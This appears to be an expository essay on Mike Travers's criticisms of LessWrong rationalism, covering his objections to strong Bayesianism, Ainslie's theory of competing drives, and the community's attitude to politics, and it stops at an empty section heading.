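# Mike Travers's Criticisms of LessWrong Rationalism on His Blog Omniorthogonal

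## Who Mike Travers is and what the LessWrong rationalists hold

Mike Travers is a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who writes the blog Omniorthogonal and comments on other sites as mtraven. He has long criticized the rationalists, a community that grew up around the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members want to reason better than people ordinarily do, with probability theory as their standard. They have little to do with philosophical rationalists such as Descartes and Leibniz, who held that knowledge comes from reason alone. Some of Travers's objections are theoretical. He thinks that much worthwhile thinking, particularly philosophy, does not consist in checking claims against evidence. Other objections come from watching the community, which he finds too individualistic and naive in hoping to stay out of politics.

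This account of Travers's views is based on his comments on the rationalists' sites, his essays for the blog Ribbonfarm and his doctoral thesis, not on the Omniorthogonal posts.

### Travers's work and writing

Travers earned a bachelor's degree in 1986, a master's in visual studies in 1988 and a doctorate in media arts and sciences in 1996, all at MIT. His two doctoral supervisors were Marvin Minsky and Mitchel Resnick. Minsky was a founder of artificial intelligence, and his "Society of Mind" theory holds that a mind is made up of many simple processes, none of them intelligent alone. Resnick studies how children learn with computers.

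*Programming with Agents* (Travers, 1996) is a thesis about making it easier to program many objects that move and react independently, as a child would need to do to build a video game or a simulation of an ant colony. The programming languages of the day made this hard because they were based on the idea of the computer as a machine that calculates or follows a list of instructions. Travers proposed building programs out of "agents", small components that a programmer can think of as having purposes and reacting to their surroundings, and wrote a visual programming environment, LiveWorld, to try the idea out. Agents with different purposes conflict, so much of the thesis is about how to settle these conflicts and show them to the user.

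The thesis predates the rationalist community, but one of its complaints is similar in spirit to Travers's later objections to the rationalists. He wrote that computers still bore the marks of their origin in mathematics, and that the resulting habits of thought were not necessarily the only or the best ones.

Travers has spent his career in scientific software. The *Michael Travers* entry in Neurotree, an online family tree of academics, lists him among the developers of BioLingua (2005), a programming environment for biologists. By 2012 he was working at Collaborative Drug Discovery, and that November he wrote his first guest post for Ribbonfarm, Venkatesh Rao's blog of long, speculative essays. In *Patterns of Refactored Agency*, he places himself "on the margins of artificial intelligence" and says he has always struggled to reconcile the scientific view of people as mechanisms with the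 everyday view that they make choices. He returned in 2013 as a "blogging resident" and wrote six more essays, on solidarity, Facebook, war, the philosopher Martin Buber, willpower and morality. In the last, *Morality for Exploded Minds*, he identifies the series' common target as the idea that each person has a simple, unitary self at the core.

Travers was arguing with the rationalists before he wrote these essays, almost from the movement's start. In a LessWrong comment, writing as mtraven, he says he has written "quite a bit since 2007(!)" on rationalism and politics. In September 2007 he commented on the blog Overcoming Bias, disputing a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its two main authors, that biased thinking lies behind human cruelty. Travers answered that clear thinking is necessary for avoiding evil but not sufficient, and pointed out that proudly rational people on the same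 blog had argued for torture as a judicial punishment. In another comment, apparently from around the crash of 2008, he responded to praise of clever elites by observing that the presumably clever people in finance "have just screwed up big time". He also commented on religion, philosophy, whether people can introspect at all, and cryonics (freezing a body or brain in the hope of reviving it later).

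Travers shares much of the rationalists' view of the world. Writing as mtraven, he says that by background, training and inclination he is "a thoroughgoing atheist materialist". He recommended to the same readers Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*, a strictly materialist treatment of free will and ethics, and he agreed with Yudkowsky that much analytic philosophy only adds formal terms to unexamined everyday ideas. He complains that the community has turned rationality and reductionism into dogma, but he isn't defending the supernatural. He accepts most of the physics but doubts that it settles as many questions as the rationalists suppose.

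### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog written mainly by Robin Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who worries about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky recalls blogging there daily about human rationality from August 2007 through May 2009 and getting about 250,000 page views a month.

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality", according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Its first content was his old posts, which became the "Sequences" and later a book. Each sequence is a series of posts on a theme, meant to be read in order because the later posts build on the earlier ones. A newcomer who objected to a claim could expect someone to tell them to read several other posts first.

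Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mostly to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had become one of LessWrong's regular contributors, started a blog of his own. Plenty of others did the same. Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, a magazine essay on the movement, recalls blogs with names like Melting Asphalt and Minding Our Way, mostly without any institution behind them and often updated at a furious rate. (Travers moved in neighbouring circles: his last Ribbonfarm essay thanks Kevin Simler, the author of Melting Asphalt, for a pointer.)

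"Rationalist" therefore came to mean a set of acquaintances as much as a set of opinions. LessWrong's page on the community quotes Alexander's 2016 definition of it as people who met through reading the site and who now befriend, date and work with one another. Members don't formally commit to any set of beliefs, which makes the group harder to criticize, because a given member may never have held a claim that Yudkowsky defends in the Sequences.

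### The programme

Still, the rationalists share a recognisable body of doctrine, which begins with psychology. People make systematic errors in reasoning, and researchers can predict the direction of those errors. For instance, people asked what they would pay to rescue birds from ponds of oil give nearly the same sum for two thousand birds as for two hundred thousand. Someone who learns the pattern might correct for it, which is the idea behind the name Overcoming Bias.

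LessWrong's stated purpose is to improve two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality means forming accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality means acting so as to achieve one's goals. A student who correctly puts her chance of failing an exam at 70 percent, then watches television all week, is doing well at the first and badly at the second if she wants to pass. The two usually support each other, since plans built on false beliefs tend to fail, but a false belief can sometimes help someone achieve a goal. For example, a job-seeker who overrates his chances may send out more applications and get a better job than a realist would.

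Yudkowsky strongly emphasizes instrumental rationality. To him, rationality is whatever systematically wins, so a rule of reasoning that reliably made people lose would not be rational. But the community's tools for winning are less developed than its tools for thinking clearly. In a personal summary of what LessWrong rationalists believe, Beshir credits them with a "partial" set of strategies for avoiding errors of thought and only a "very partial" one for achieving their values. Beshir describes the whole as "a mixture of analytic philosophy and pop cognitive science", which seems a fair description of the Sequences.

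The definition of instrumental rationality also takes goals as given. Travers is suspicious of this in self-help writing, because becoming more dedicated to a goal is an improvement only if it was the right goal to have.

### Bayes' rule

Errors need something to be errors from. For the rationalists that standard is probability theory, and above all Bayes' rule, a formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence:

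P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, counting every hypothesis under consideration. The result, P(H | E), is the revised probability of the hypothesis, or the posterior.

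Suppose a friend has a coin that is equally likely to be fair or double-headed. She tosses it three times and gets three heads. A double-headed coin always produces three heads, while a fair coin does so with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The overall probability of three heads is therefore (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/8) = 9/16. The probability that the coin is double-headed and lands heads three times is 1/2 × 1 = 8/16. So, given three heads, the probability that the coin is double-headed is 8/16 divided by 9/16, which is 8/9.

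Working in odds is quicker. The odds that the coin is double-headed start at 1 to 1. Each head is twice as likely from a double-headed coin as from a fair one, so each head doubles the odds, first to 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1. These odds correspond to probabilities of 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. A single tail would reduce the probability of a double-headed coin to zero, and no later run of heads could raise it.

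The prior matters a great deal. If the friend had drawn her coin from a bag in which only one coin in a thousand was double-headed, the odds would start at 1 to 999, and three heads would raise them only to 8 to 999, which is under one percent. The probability would not pass one half until the tenth head in a row. Two people who both apply the rule correctly can therefore see the same three tosses and reach very different beliefs because they started with different priors, though more tosses would bring their beliefs closer.

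The example also explains a remark in Yudkowsky's early post *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* that, for a true Bayesian, information never has negative expected utility. This means that looking at free evidence can't make such a reasoner worse off on average. Suppose you win a dollar for correctly naming the type of coin. With no tosses you can only guess, so you win 50 cents on average. If you can watch three tosses first, you say "double-headed" after three heads and "fair" otherwise. You are then always right about a double-headed coin and right seven times in eight about a fair one, so you win 15/16 of a dollar on average, about 94 cents. If the tosses had been uninformative, you could have ignored them and been no worse off.

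Real people fall short of this, and *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* describes one way they do. Someone who learns the list of human biases can apply it selectively, finding a bias behind every argument he dislikes and none behind his own. Clever people are especially good at this. Yudkowsky says in the post that he has seen people "severely messed up" this way. Because he founded the movement, which teaches people about biases, the criticism that rationalists use their vocabulary to win arguments has a precedent inside it.

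### What strong Bayesianism adds

Hardly anybody disputes Bayes' rule, which follows in a couple of lines from the definition of conditional probability. Few people dispute that Bayesian methods are useful, either. Engineers use them to filter spam, and doctors use them to work out what a positive test means when the disease is rare. A person can accept all of this and make only the modest claim that Bayes' rule is one good tool among many.

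Strong Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal against which all thinking should be judged. It does not require people to calculate probabilities explicitly, and its defenders admit that exact calculation is infeasible for most real questions, which involve too many hypotheses. They argue that when people succeed with other methods, such as rules of thumb, intuition or asking an expert, it is because those methods approximate the Bayesian answer, and that people who know the ideal have a better chance of finding a good approximation. On this view, whatever an approximation leaves out is a loss, even when the loss is unavoidable.

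One standard argument for the ideal uses bets. Imagine someone who gives a 60 percent probability to heads and also a 60 percent probability to tails on the same toss. He should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands heads, and the same for a ticket worth a dollar if it lands tails. He pays $1.20, collects $1 and loses 20 cents however the coin lands. Probabilities that obey the usual rules never expose anyone to a guaranteed loss of this kind. This is a good argument for keeping one's degrees of belief consistent with one another. It doesn't show whether the prior was sensible, and it applies only to thinking that already takes the form of assigning probabilities to definite statements. The strong view also requires the claim that all thinking worth the name either has that form or is a stand-in for something that does.

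Travers's theoretical objections concern that added step. Writing as mtraven, he tells a LessWrong commenter that philosophy offers "alternate points of view" rather than claims that evidence could prove or disprove. That kind of thinking has no obvious place for a prior or a posterior. If he is right, this is a problem for strong Bayesianism but not for the spam filter.

His observations about the community can't count against the mathematics in the same way, because a group of people could hold a correct theory of ideal reasoning and still reason badly. His observations do count against the belief that studying the theory and the list of biases has made the rationalists better at thinking than other people. Someone with the modest view of Bayes might hold that belief as firmly as someone with the strong view.

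## The argument from theory: Bayesian reasoning as an account of all thought

Travers's remark that philosophy offers "alternate points of view" implies that a theory of how to weigh claims against evidence, however good, can't be a theory of all thinking. The argument is that philosophy is worthwhile thinking, but evidence can't prove or disprove a way of looking at things.

A rationalist could answer that people adopt a point of view because it helps them understand or predict something, and that if it never does, this counts against it. Evidence would then bear on points of view, if slowly. That is fair, but it concerns how people judge a point of view they already have. Bayes' rule doesn't provide a way to come up with one. A coin can illustrate how much this can matter, though Travers doesn't use this example.

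### The missing hypothesis

Suppose the friend whose coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed keeps tossing after the three heads. The fourth toss is a tail, which rules out the double-headed coin and gives the fair coin, the only other hypothesis, probability 1. She tosses four more times, and the whole run is HHHTHHHT.

Most people would be getting suspicious. She might be using a device that repeats HHHT forever instead of an ordinary coin. That would fit the tosses perfectly. But someone who listed only two hypotheses and reasons strictly by the rule can't become suspicious, because no evidence can lower a probability of 1. If HHHT came up a thousand times in a row, he would still be certain that the coin was fair and offer even odds on the next toss.

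Noticing that a fair coin produces HHHTHHHT with a probability of only 1/256 wouldn't help him either, because every other run of eight tosses is equally likely. The run looks odd only to someone with at least a vague idea of what else could have caused it.

If the device is now added to the list, with starting odds of 1 to 1,024 against the fair coin, each toss that fits the pattern doubles those odds, because the device is certain to produce it and the fair coin has only an even chance. After eight tosses the odds are 256 to 1,024, so the probability of the device is 20 percent. It rises to 80 percent after twelve tosses and to over 98 percent after sixteen. Updating works very well here, but only once somebody has thought of the device.

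A careful Bayesian would avoid giving any hypothesis a probability of 1, so he might reserve one percent for "something I haven't thought of". But to update, he needs the probability of HHHTHHHT given something he hasn't thought of, and he has no way to calculate it. If he guesses 1/256, the reserve never grows, and if he guesses a higher number, it grows only because of his guess.

### Putting every hypothesis on the list

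Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed a more ambitious solution in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that could have produced the data, and gives shorter programs more weight. The weight of a sequence x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs whose output begins with x

where L is the length of each program in bits. One extra bit halves a program's weight. (The programs must be in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the weights can't add up to more than 1.) To predict the next toss, the method compares the weight of the tosses so far followed by a head with their weight followed by a tail.

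A program that prints HHHT over and over is short and stays the same length however many tosses it has to match. A program that lists an irregular run has to contain the run, so it needs about one more bit for each toss. A simple pattern that keeps fitting therefore soon becomes the more probable explanation. The starting odds of 1 to 1,024 correspond to a ten-bit handicap. Nobody has to think of the device, because every computable pattern is on the list from the start.

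In principle this answers the objection, at least for a world that a computer program could describe. But nobody can carry it out, so a person looking at HHHTHHHT still has to spot the pattern himself. An exact calculation would require knowing which programs will eventually print the sequence and which will run for ever without doing so, and a 1936 proof by Alan Turing implies that no general procedure can determine this. A computer can approximate the weights by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't tell in general how close it has got. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a pattern that is short to describe in one may be long in another. This difference matters when there are only eight tosses, though it stops mattering with enough data.

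Yudkowsky doesn't regard this as a defeat. In a 2018 essay, *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, he defends probability theory as a standard rather than a procedure. He thinks of it as a law that governs how well any method of thinking can work. In the same way, a straight line is the shortest route between two towns even if a mountain stops anyone from driving along it.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the calculations are too hard, but a less convincing one to the complaint about missing hypotheses. A driver can measure the straight line on a map and see how much longer the road is, but for most real questions nobody can work out the ideal answer and compare their own with it. The law may therefore hold and still give them very little guidance.

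### Other critics of strong Bayesianism

Yudkowsky wasn't answering Travers. The best-known exchange on the subject was between David Chapman, a former AI researcher at MIT, and Scott Alexander. In 2013 Chapman criticized what he called "pop Bayesianism", arguing that probability theory is useful once someone has formulated a problem, but that formulating it is often most of the work. Alexander answered that Bayesianism makes more sense when compared with the alternatives. Some people treat every belief as simply true or false, and others conclude that nobody can know anything because nothing is certain. Alexander argued that thinking in degrees of belief avoids both mistakes.

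Alexander is right that this is worth having, but he is defending the modest view. Chapman could accept that view without changing his mind about which part of reasoning is hard.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher within the LessWrong community, later made a more thorough case against the strong view. In essays from 2020 and 2024, he argued that an ideal that ignores the limits of real minds may be a poor guide to how they should think, and that many useful beliefs aren't simply true or false. The hypothesis that the friend's coin is fair can illustrate the second point. It is strictly false, because no physical coin is exactly fair, but it may still be a good thing to believe. A statistician can fix this by considering a range of slightly biased coins. It is harder to find an equivalent for a claim such as "the rationalists are naive about politics", which is vague in several ways at once.

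### Keeping more than one worldview

In his November 2012 Ribbonfarm essay, Travers suggests that "consistency is overrated". He argues that people need both the scientific view of themselves as mechanisms and the everyday one, so they keep both, even though the two are inconsistent, and use whichever suits the occasion. He points out that most scientists are materialists in the lab but treat other people normally.

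The essay then lists nine ways of changing the usual story about who is acting. One can split a person into several agents, or treat a whole country as one. One can also reverse the roles, so that potato chips act on the person eating them. Richard Dawkins's selfish gene is another example, treating genes as agents whose interests can conflict with those of the individuals carrying them. Travers gives a use and a danger for nearly every one. Seeing oneself as pushed around by potato chips is good for humility, but it can also lead to helplessness.

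This directly challenges strong Bayesianism, which requires a single consistent set of probabilities for every occasion, only if Travers's worldviews contradict each other. Someone who held two contradictory sets of probabilities could lose money to a clever bookmaker, like the man who gave 60 percent to both heads and tails. It isn't clear that Travers's worldviews conflict in this sense. A hiker uses a flat map and a pilot uses a globe, and neither thinks the earth is both flat and round. Travers suggests that agency is a "way of talking about phenomena" rather than a basic feature of the universe. If so, nobody could bet on a statement like his "The food in the fridge wants to be eaten," and the bookmaker objection doesn't apply. But this argument then depends on the earlier one about philosophy, because in both he defends ways of looking at things rather than rival claims of fact.

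He also has a practical reason for switching between them. He finds it easier to resist distractions if he imagines them as agents trying to get his attention, perhaps because people have so much practice saying no to other people. He doesn't need to believe that a website wants anything. Yudkowsky judges methods by their results, so he should not object to the trick if it works.

### A mind with many goals

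Travers's most developed theoretical argument is about goals. In *The Government Within* (October 2013), he describes the mind as "a disorderly riot of conflicting drives", many of them unconscious. He takes the details from George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who works on addiction and whose book *Breakdown of Will* treats a person as a population of competing interests.

Ainslie begins with the way people discount rewards that are some time away. An economist's ideal agent discounts at a constant rate, say ten percent a day. Real people and animals instead discount along a hyperbola, which rises very steeply as the reward gets close. In its simplest form, the present value of a reward is

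V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1 per day, that a dessert in ten days' time is worth 10, and that the benefit of skipping it is worth 15 but arrives three days later. Today the dessert is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and skipping it is worth 15/14, or about 1.07. So the person resolves to skip it. When the tenth day comes, the dessert is worth 10 and skipping it is worth only 15/4, or 3.75, so he eats it. Someone who discounted by ten percent a day would value the two at about 3.5 and 3.8 today and at 10 and 10.9 on the day, and would keep to the resolution.

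Travers draws part of the moral himself. Inconsistent preferences are a problem for "a would-be rational agent", because people can't trust themselves to pursue the same goals in future. Neither Bayes' rule nor LessWrong comes up in the essay, however, so applying it to them is an inference. The argument would go like this:

1. A person is a collection of competing drives with no central authority.

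2. Many of these drives are hidden from the person, and which of them wins can change merely because time passes.

3. The rationalists' ideal reasoner is a single agent with one set of beliefs and one stable set of goals.

4. So the ideal takes for granted a unity that real people have to construct, and can't explain how they do it.

The first two steps are Travers's, and the evidence for hyperbolic discounting supports at least the part about time. It is hard to get from these steps to a conclusion about Bayes' rule, because the rule is about beliefs, and a person torn between a diet and a dessert may have no doubt about the calories. The argument bears more directly on the other half of the rationalists' theory, expected utility, which recommends the action with the best average outcome, given the agent's goals.

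It does apply to beliefs indirectly, because the betting argument for probability theory assumes that a single agent places the bets. If one of a person's drives gives heads a 60 percent probability and another gives tails 60 percent, each is consistent on its own. But if both bet from the same wallet, the person is as sure to lose money as someone who held both beliefs at once. To avoid this, the drives have to settle on a shared probability, and the betting argument doesn't determine which one. They could average their probabilities, or one could adopt the other's.

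A rationalist would probably say that this is why people should try to become more unified, and Travers would partly agree. *The Government Within* connects disunity with addiction and procrastination, and describes several of Ainslie's remedies. Ulysses had his men tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. An alcoholic can take a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. A dieter can adopt a rule against desserts, so that eating one also damages his confidence in his own resolutions, which may be enough to stop him. In each case, one of the person's present interests bargains with his future self. For Ainslie, the self exists mainly to make and enforce such bargains. Travers compares it to a prime minister who speaks for whichever faction is strongest and has no power of his own.

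Ngo raises a similar question about people who describe minds as bundles of "shards", or separate learned drives. Writing as ricraz in *ricraz's Shortform*, he complains that they are so keen to rebut the picture of a rational maximizer that they neglect the most interesting problem, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. His example is ordinary moral feelings, such as caring about other people's welfare, combining into something like a consistent utilitarian. Travers does address the problem, since most of his essay is about how a self gets put together. But if drives can combine in this way, it could be reasonable to describe some minds as single agents eventually, even if they don't start out that way.

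One reader of *The Government Within*, who was not speaking for LessWrong, replied to Travers directly. The reader suggested that preferences change because new information keeps coming in, and that too much willpower would mean ignoring it. This explanation is very Bayesian, and it fits a person who gives up on a career after discovering what the work is like. But it doesn't fit the dieter, who learns nothing new between day one and day ten and changes his mind only because the dessert is closer.

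Travers returned to the subject that December in *Morality for Exploded Minds*, which contrasts "a collection of drives" with "a pointlike reasoning agent" and asks why people feel obliged to be the second. His answer is largely social. The state issues one tax record per person, employers expect stable characteristics, and friends expect people to keep their promises. He also thinks that people build their idea of themselves by modelling others, who are modelling them in turn, so self-interest never exists in pure form. Travers accepts that people can't escape the duties of personhood, and recommends only that they relax about who they are and let a variety of inner agents take control.

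Both sides think people have to make a unified self, but they disagree about how unified it should be. The rationalist ideal has no obvious stopping point short of complete consistency. Travers shares Ainslie's worry that pursuing willpower too hard can be self-defeating, though he doesn't say how anyone would know when they had reached the right amount. He also acknowledges that explaining a mind by smaller minds inside it risks an infinite regress, and that he can't fully follow Ainslie's account of how bargaining produces a self, or judge whether to believe it.

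### Protests and proposals

Engineers have tried building something like a mind without a central controller. At MIT in the 1980s, Rodney Brooks made robots out of many small modules that reacted to their surroundings, with no overall plan and no model of the world. If a leg of his insect-like robot hit an obstacle, it lifted higher. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture. Travers was around MIT at the time and recalls that Minsky, his future supervisor, "absolutely hated it". Travers tried a couple of times to reconcile the two camps but failed.

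In *Selling Nonapples*, a November 2008 post aimed mainly at Brooks, Yudkowsky argues that rejecting a method is not the same as proposing one. He gives the example of a wagon-builder whose wooden wagons keep catching fire, and who announces that he will build the next one out of "nonwood". This is useless because nonwood includes nearly everything in the universe, and most of it would make a terrible wagon. According to Yudkowsky, Brooks gave up central control, planning and a model of the world without replacing them, so his programmers had to put the order back by hand.

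Yudkowsky contrasts Brooks with Sebastian Thrun, whose team won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars across 212 kilometres of desert. As Yudkowsky remembers it, Thrun said the key was to combine uncertain information from many sensors in a common probabilistic form. Thrun had also written a programming language, CES, that handles probabilities directly and lets programmers leave gaps for the robot to fill in by training. He used it to program a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines, and the robot needed under two hours of training. Thrun said comparable systems usually took at least a hundred times as much code. A 5,000-line program for locating a robot shrank to 52 lines.

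These numbers are impressive, but they support the modest view of Bayes more than the strong one. A programmer had already specified the kinds of uncertainty the mail robot would handle, and the robot didn't have to identify any that the programmer had left out.

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky was unfair to Brooks. Shane said a roboticist whose team had won a robot football championship had told him that subsumption worked really well and that all the top teams used it. Yudkowsky said he would treat his own view as unstable until he had more evidence. Venu argued that subsumption must be a real architecture if people had built working robots with it. Yudkowsky replied that almost any idea in AI can work on a few examples and that the hard part is scaling it up. Another commenter had found no mention of CES in the winning car team's paper and asked whether the car had used it at all.

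Alexander, commenting as Yvain, raised the best objection. He argued that saying "not that" can be very useful if "that" is an attractive trap. For someone stuck in a ditch, climbing the first ten metres may take most of the effort of travelling a mile. People who hear "not X" start thinking about the problem again rather than picking at random from everything else. Yudkowsky conceded that this was a fair point when someone has specific bad beliefs to get rid of.

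Yudkowsky's post doesn't mention Travers, and its criticism doesn't fit him well on the subject of goals. Ainslie's theory specifies a curve and predicts when people will give in to temptation, so it says more than that choice is "non-rational". A later commenter defended behavioural economists in the same way, since they use hyperbolic discounting and not merely "nonexponential" discounting.

The criticism has more force on the subject of belief, because "alternate points of view" isn't a method. The closest Travers comes to offering one is his list of ways to change the story about who is acting, which he calls a "grab-bag of tricks". Still, such a trick might have helped with the coin. Someone who asked what the friend might be doing, instead of what the coin was like, could easily have thought of the device. He could then have used Bayes' rule to decide how seriously to take the idea.

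## The argument from observation: the community's culture and its claim to reason better

Travers's observations of the rationalists are mostly about politics. He states them most fully in an Omniorthogonal post, *Three forms of antipolitics* (2015), which compares rationalism with two other movements popular among programmers, libertarianism and neoreaction. Neoreaction's founder, the blogger Mencius Moldbug, wanted to replace democracy with an absolute monarch. Travers thinks each movement treats a useful idea as sufficient for everything. Libertarians "fetishize" property rights and the market, neoreactionaries do the same with centralized power, and rationalists with objectivity. He thinks each attracts people with a neat set of rules that would make ordinary politics unnecessary.

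He attributes this to personality. He assumes that nerds have something like a mild form of Asperger's syndrome, which makes them good at formal reasoning and bad at dealing with people, so they apply "board-game thinking" to the real world. He calls himself a "bigtime nerd" who kind of hates politics, and says that arguing with these movements is "a battle with a part of myself".

### Staying out of politics

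Travers was answering Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. Yudkowsky argues that people evolved in conditions where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get them killed, so they still "go funny in the head" when they argue about the minimum wage. He advises anyone making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics if possible, but says he isn't asking for an apolitical blog.

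Travers takes him to be making a much broader claim, that politics gets in the way of "pure objective cognition". But some rationalists did hold this broader view. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the community's view of politics as "mostly bunk" had helped convince them that the site was "a den of sanity". Another commenter objected that conflict is inevitable in any society and that politics is a way of keeping it peaceful, and Travers would probably have agreed.

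Travers's main objection is that politics is less about what is true than about what people want and how they work together to get it. Suppose half the people in a town want to build housing on its last empty field and the other half want a park. With better reasoning, they could work out how far the housing would lower rents. A utilitarian might also add up the benefits of each option to everyone and pick the one with the larger total. But politics would still be needed to get the residents to agree to that method and the losers to accept the result.

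Yudkowsky could accept all this, since his essay is about why people misjudge the facts once they have picked a side. He and Travers disagree over whether a group can stay out of politics. Travers says that people who try to avoid politics give themselves over to "the manipulations of others". He adds that the rationalists are already political because they have an agenda, just as Amnesty International does. Writing as mtraven on LessWrong, he was ruder, saying that people who think they are free of politics are in the grip of "one of the more deadly forms of it".

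The comparison with Amnesty makes the charge of being political easy to accept but also rather mild, since nearly every group that wants something is political in this sense. Many rationalists openly campaign for effective charity or for caution about AI.

Travers had been making a similar argument since the September 2007 dispute about torture on Overcoming Bias. He wrote then that at some point in politics people have to stop talking, choose a side and fight for it. Robin Hanson replied that he wasn't sure what "objective, apolitical" meant, but hoped people on the blog would imagine being uncertain and then ask which side the evidence supported. Travers asked what evidence anyone had produced in favour of torture. He thought reasoning from first principles about practical affairs was very unreliable without help from intuition.

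The two camps disagreed less than they seemed to. When someone in the discussion warned against opening our minds so far "that our souls fall out", Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Travers linked to a post on his blog where he had argued that forcing people to choose sides is often bad.

### How good is the evidence?

Travers says rationalists recoil from collective life. As evidence, he quotes one commenter on Scott Alexander's blog who feels "actively creeped out" by many public displays of shared emotion, but many people who aren't rationalists feel the same way.

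Travers has a better argument about the three movements. Their ideas conflict, yet people move easily from one to another, so he infers that a taste for simple rule systems must unite them. This is possible, but people also move between groups because they live in the same city, work in the same industry and read the same blogs. If Travers is right, people with a taste for formal systems should move between the movements just as easily even when they don't know each other, and he offers no evidence on whether they do.

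Sheon Han reports in Asterisk that about 20 percent of respondents to a 2024 survey of the community called themselves libertarian, against 35 percent liberal and 30 percent social democratic. These figures don't refute Travers, because social democrats can dislike politics too. Han, a once-keen reader who never joined the community, also partly supports him. He found that some rationalists wrote about policy in meticulous detail, while others engaged in "dorm-room theorizing" that redesigned society from scratch.

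Reading a community's blogs for years is a good way to learn what its members praise, which arguments they repeat and how they treat people who object. But blogs are poor evidence of how common a trait is, because most readers never comment and those who do may be unusual. They also provide no comparison with other groups. To show that rationalists are especially averse to politics, for example, a critic would need to know how other software engineers feel about it.

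Commenters on *Three forms of antipolitics* mostly argued about models. Christopher Johnson agreed with the description of young American nerds but defended the wish for formal models of power, citing the rule of law. Jed added that democracy is a simple formal mechanism, which politicians can game but seem unable to abandon. This is a good objection because an election replaces a fight with a rule for counting votes, and Travers doubts that a well-engineered formal system can replace politics. He answered that democracy also makes power legitimate, much as church ritual once did for kings.

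Travers told Johnson that the rationalists he knows are "plenty smart enough" to understand that a model has limits, yet "seem more in thrall to models than most people". This is a better charge than the one about fetishizing objectivity because it concerns how people behave, which someone could in principle check. The readers who replied were not speaking for LessWrong. In the shortest reply, a reader said that the warning about manipulation "sounds like something a manipulative other would say".

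### Outside scholarship and religion

Travers found LessWrong provincial. He once posted a line there from Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher known for attacking the idea of a single scientific method, to the effect that the best education immunizes people against "systematic attempts at education". He later admitted that he had deliberately not said which book it came from. The book was *Farewell to Reason*, and he hadn't thought it would play well "in this Peoria of thought". (Peoria, Illinois, is a byword for conventional American taste.)

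Travers didn't always defend outside scholarship well. When a commenter asked what separates philosophy from nonsense if its arguments don't rest on evidence, he replied, "People think it makes sense." That answer doesn't rule out astrology, which people also think makes sense. He also recommended a paper on Heidegger and AI while admitting that he doesn't really understand Heidegger.

Yudkowsky is impatient with philosophers. He has written that philosophy "doesn't resolve things, it compiles positions and arguments", and that this is too slow for someone who has to build something that works. Alexander defended him in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, a reply to a different critic, Topher Hallquist, who had accused the community of "crackpot tendencies". Alexander pointed out that Yudkowsky warned readers of his posts on quantum physics that other views exist, and told them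 to check a textbook or ask a physicist they trusted. Yudkowsky also engages with experts directly, though he doesn't defer to them. He argued about consciousness with the philosopher David Chalmers in the comments on LessWrong.

Han's complaint in Asterisk is closer to Travers's. He says that rationalists draw on the same few admired books and one another's blogs, so their citations become circular. Someone willing to debate a philosopher can still have this problem.

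Travers is an atheist, but he is drawn to religious writing. He begins his Ribbonfarm essay *I and Thou and Life in Aspergerstan* with the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, whose mystical overtones he finds powerful and "somewhat dangerous", though he can't entirely accept what Buber says. On LessWrong he praised one member's account of personal experiences and said that he had been thinking of writing something like "mysticism for rationalists" himself. At least one person in Peoria had apparently already done so.

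### Confidence

Hallquist had also accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence, and Alexander conceded the point. He finds Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck a lot of the time" and has told him so. Yudkowsky referred him to an essay arguing that people should track their uncertainty internally without worrying too much about broadcasting it. Alexander wasn't persuaded. The policy is convenient for a confident writer because readers can't check uncertainty that he keeps to himself.

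However, strange behaviour such as signing up for cryonics is not good evidence of overconfidence. Alexander reports that LessWrong members who had signed up to be frozen gave it, on average, only a 12 percent chance of working. They were less optimistic than similar members who hadn't signed up, but they thought a small chance of immortality was worth a few dollars a month.

In 2017 the economist Tyler Cowen made a criticism much like Travers's. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that he enjoyed the rationalists' writing but thought they should call themselves "the irrationality community". He considered their outlook another kind of religion and very specific to one culture, and objected to the idea that it was the "true, objective vantage point". Julia Galef, a writer in the community, answered that nearly everybody is overconfident and that rationalists at least work against their overconfidence,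 for instance by asking for criticism and stating how unsure they are.

Bryan Caplan, another economist and a friend of the movement, defended it by saying that its fundamentals do provide "the one true, objective vantage point". So Travers's talk of fetishizing objectivity had some basis. But Caplan also thought the rationalists had two large blind spots, utilitarian ethics and science-fiction scenarios. A rationalist blogger replied that Caplan's praise went too far. "We know we have it wrong!" the blogger wrote, pointing to the name LessWrong. The blogger also worried that members were all absorbing the same ideas because so many had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area.

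Galef's defence is partly fair, because singling out the rationalists for overconfidence is unreasonable if everyone is overconfident. But they also claim to have learned to do better, and effort alone doesn't show that they have.

Travers can be confident without much argument himself. In *Blogyear 2015 in review* (2015), he writes that he is "pretty sure" the people worried about AI risk are wrong, "but I am not sure why I believe that". He thinks the reason might be worth working out, since some of these people are very smart.

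### "A bit of a cult"

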